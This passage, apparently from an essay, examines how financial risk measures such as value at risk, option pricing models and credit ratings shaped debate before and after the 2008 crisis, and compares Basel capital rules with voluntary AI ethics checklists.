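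Suppose two banks each lose more than 10 million on exactly ten of 1,000 trading days, so both have a value at risk of 10 million. The first bank loses 12 million each time. The second loses 12 million on nine of the days and 900 million on the tenth, which might bankrupt it. Expected shortfall, a different measure, is the average loss on the days when losses exceed the value at risk. It is 12 million for the first bank and (9 × 12 + 900) / 10 = 100.8 million for the second.

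Regulators treated value at risk as incomplete. When they let banks use their own models to calculate capital in the 1990s, they required capital of at least three times the ten-day figure and asked banks to test extreme scenarios as well. But the multiplier didn't account for the size of the worst losses, which value at risk ignores.

Lockwood (2017), a political scientist, argues that regulators left many derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) largely alone because they saw financial firms as competent managers of risk. In Lockwood's view, value at risk helped create that impression. A bank that can state its likely losses to the nearest million seems to have the future under control, and it becomes harder to think of other ways to prepare for a disaster.

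*Counterperformativity*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and the literary theorist Alice Bamford, gives an example of a calculation that seems to have ended a moral argument. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price. Many people once regarded options as little better than bets, and one American regulator compared them to "marijuana and thalidomide". In 1973, economists published the Black–Scholes model, a formula for what an option ought to cost. According to the paper, a lawyer for the Chicago options exchange believed that the model had removed the issue of gambling. "It wasn't speculation or gambling, it was efficient pricing," he said.

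This looks like what Deetz called neutralisation, because the question changed from whether people should trade options to whether the price was right. But the lawyer worked for the exchange and was recalling events years later. Regulators had also allowed the exchange to open before most traders adopted the model, so somebody had already overcome the objection without it.

The model also gave traders more to talk about. It let them compare dozens of options on one scale, volatility, which measures how much a price moves. Soon they spoke of buying and selling volatility.

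MacKenzie and Bamford also describe people who recognised the limits of the standard models. In the 1960s, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot argued that extreme price changes were far more common than the usual bell curve implied. Most financial economists soon abandoned his approach, and Lockwood thinks this alternative became less thinkable. But when MacKenzie did fieldwork in Chicago in 1999 and 2000, he found the clearing house at the centre of the American options market using such models daily, because its managers wanted protection from extreme events.

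### Traders who doubted the mortgages but trusted the grade

Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of American mortgages and sold investors layers of each pool. If homeowners stopped paying, the bottom layer lost money first and the top layer last. Credit-rating agencies, which are private firms that grade debts, gave the top layers their best grade, AAA, and riskier layers lower grades such as BBB. Banks then pooled the BBB layers, divided that pool into new layers, and typically got an AAA grade for more than half of it.

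Credit ratings worked much like official categories. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) cites a survey in which 74 per cent of American fund managers couldn't buy debt rated below a certain grade. Regulators also let banks hold less capital against highly rated debt.

The rating agencies published their models, including as software anyone could download. Banks used the software to search for the highest-paying, and therefore riskiest, debts that would still get the grade they wanted. Mortgage securities then defaulted at around a hundred times the rates that Standard & Poor's had assumed in 2006. MacKenzie and Bamford think that the assumptions were reasonable given past experience but that people undermined them by exploiting the model. They call this counterperformativity, meaning that using a model makes the world less like the model.

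The division of labour also mattered. Drawing on 87 interviews, MacKenzie found that the rating agencies had one group for mortgage pools and another for pools of company debts. The second group handled the double-layered products and relied on the first group's grades. Neither group had to treat these products as something new. Bourdieu would recognise categories that fitted an existing division of work.

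The most revealing case is a trade by a group at the investment bank Morgan Stanley. The traders rightly expected many homeowners to default, so they bought what was in effect insurance on $2 billion of BBB layers. To pay for this expensive insurance, they sold other investors insurance on at least $16 billion of double-layered products graded AAA. But those products consisted largely of BBB layers like the ones they were betting against. When enough BBB layers failed together, the AAA products failed too, and the trade lost $9 billion.

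According to MacKenzie, a specialist in company debts elsewhere in the bank would have spotted the danger, and the bank wouldn't have let that specialist take such a risk. He can't be sure what the traders were thinking, but he thinks they probably just believed that AAA must be much safer than BBB. They had questioned the mortgages but not the rating, which is about as close to doxa as anything in his account.

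Investors who doubted the market helped it grow. To bet against mortgages, they needed someone to take the other side, and banks built new products to do so. For a time, the investors' money gave banks more to sell. One fund manager, John Paulson, made $15 billion for his fund in 2007, mostly from such bets.

### What the crisis reopened

In January 2006, a group of indices called the ABX gave standard packages of mortgage securities a public price. The indices fell sharply early in 2007. Auditors then pressed banks to value their own holdings in line with the indices, partly because the auditors didn't want to seem lenient after earlier accounting scandals. Some bankers replied that the prices were unreliable, and critics thought valuing holdings this way made the crisis worse. In October 2008, the International Monetary Fund estimated total losses at $1.4 trillion, more than half of them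 on mortgage securities and similar products.

The losses became visible only because someone created a public measure and someone else could make the banks use it.

Bourdieu's theory predicts that users will dispute a code's categories after a crisis, and regulators did. Central Banking's *Basel Committee proposes scrapping VAR* describes the Committee's May 2012 proposal to replace value at risk with expected shortfall. The Committee also added a minimum ratio of capital to total assets that ignores risk weights. In the United States, Congress went further in 2010 and restricted banks' trading for their own profit. As with the EU's AI Act, it was politicians who asked whether companies should engage in an activity at all.

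In 2009, the Committee admitted new members, including China, India, South Africa, Hong Kong and Singapore. The last two had complained about the OECD line. Algeria still has no seat. Families who lost their homes were represented only by governments, which also had to consider their banks. Lockwood thinks regulators' continued trust in financial firms helps explain why derivatives reform remained limited.

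The zero weight for government debt also remained. The Committee later dropped the OECD test but still let regulators apply a zero weight to their own government's debt in its own currency. The EU did this for all its members. In 2012, private investors in Greek government bonds lost more than half of the bonds' face value. The Committee began reviewing the rules on government debt in 2015, and in December 2017 it announced that it had reached no consensus and would change nothing (Basel Committee, 2017). According to VoxEU, a very similar debate decades earlier had ended the same way.

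The Committee did invite comments on its ideas. The Spanish bank BBVA said in its *BCBS discussion paper on the regulatory treatment of sovereign exposures* (2018) that it agreed with the decision. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), which lobbies for banks, sent a confidential letter but said publicly that it supported a pause before any change (IIF, 2018).

Experts discussed the subject for two years, so debate wasn't closed in the sense that nobody raised it. Caution was also reasonable, since new rules could unsettle the markets in which governments borrow. But governments whose officials help to write the rules also borrow from banks, and a higher risk weight on their debt would make that borrowing more expensive. An argument can continue for decades if everyone is free to make it but the people who could act on it have reason not to.

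Memories of the crisis may also be fading. American regulators proposed stricter capital rules in 2023 and withdrew them in March 2026, according to *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (R Street Institute, 2026). *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (CFi.CN, 2026) reports that the new version would cut large banks' required capital by about 5 per cent, whereas the earlier plan might have raised it by 20 per cent. *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was preparing to finish the rules.

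Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve will ask for comments every year on the models and scenarios it uses to test whether banks could survive a crisis. Anyone may comment, though banks have more staff who can. If the Federal Reserve also reveals enough for outsiders to criticise the models properly, banks may learn how to pass the tests, as they did with the rating agencies' software.

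### Whose losses get counted

The Basel Committee can't make law. National regulators gave its rules legal force, as American regulators did in finalising the *General Risk-Based Capital Rules* in 1989, and supervisors then checked whether banks obeyed. Most AI ethics checklists have neither legal force nor supervisors to check compliance, although Europe's harmonised standards come closer to having both.

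Legally binding rules could discourage debate inside a company more than voluntary checklists do. A bank can't hold less capital than the legal minimum, even if an employee has a good argument that a risk weight is wrong, so she has little to gain by making that argument at work. An engineer who dislikes a question on a voluntary checklist can persuade her team to delete it.

Legal force gives people outside the company a reason to argue about a rule. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, expects the revised American rules to draw banks back into mortgage lending, which they had neglected. With that much money involved, banks will write letters and politicians will ask questions. Few people would lobby over a checklist that its users can ignore. But even banks may put off work on a rule that isn't yet urgent. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026),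 in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, report that risk teams will struggle to get resources because the American proposal has no deadline. An engineer who wants time for a voluntary checklist is probably in an even weaker position.

Finance also has a common unit, money. Critics of a risk weight can compare the capital a bank set aside with what it lost, and the bank will find the comparison hard to dismiss. AI ethics has no such unit for adding up false accusations of cheating and invasions of students' privacy. Critics therefore have more trouble proving that a checklist has failed, though a company also can't end an argument as easily by citing a total.

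Even in finance, the unit leaves out a great deal, much as the tenant's court case left out the landlord's contempt. If a family owes 180,000 on its mortgage and the bank sells the house for 150,000, the bank records a loss of 30,000, but not that the children had to change schools.

The most important difference is who bears the loss. Banks passed some of the cost of the 2008 crisis to taxpayers, homeowners and people who lost their jobs, but they also lost enough of their own money to threaten their survival, so they couldn't ignore the losses. If a hiring tool rejects a good applicant, the company that sells it usually loses nothing, and the applicant may never know. There is no public index of wrongly rejected applicants, and no auditor makes companies consult one.

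A researcher could study this difference within a single bank. A fraud-detection model can miss a fraud, which usually costs the bank money, or block an honest customer's card, which mostly harms the customer. Suppose staff complete a checklist that covers both errors. If visible losses keep discussion open, staff should keep arguing about missed frauds while complaints about blocked cards fade. The bank could then start compensating every customer whose card it wrongly blocked, so that both errors appeared in its accounts, and the researcher could see whether the complaints came back.
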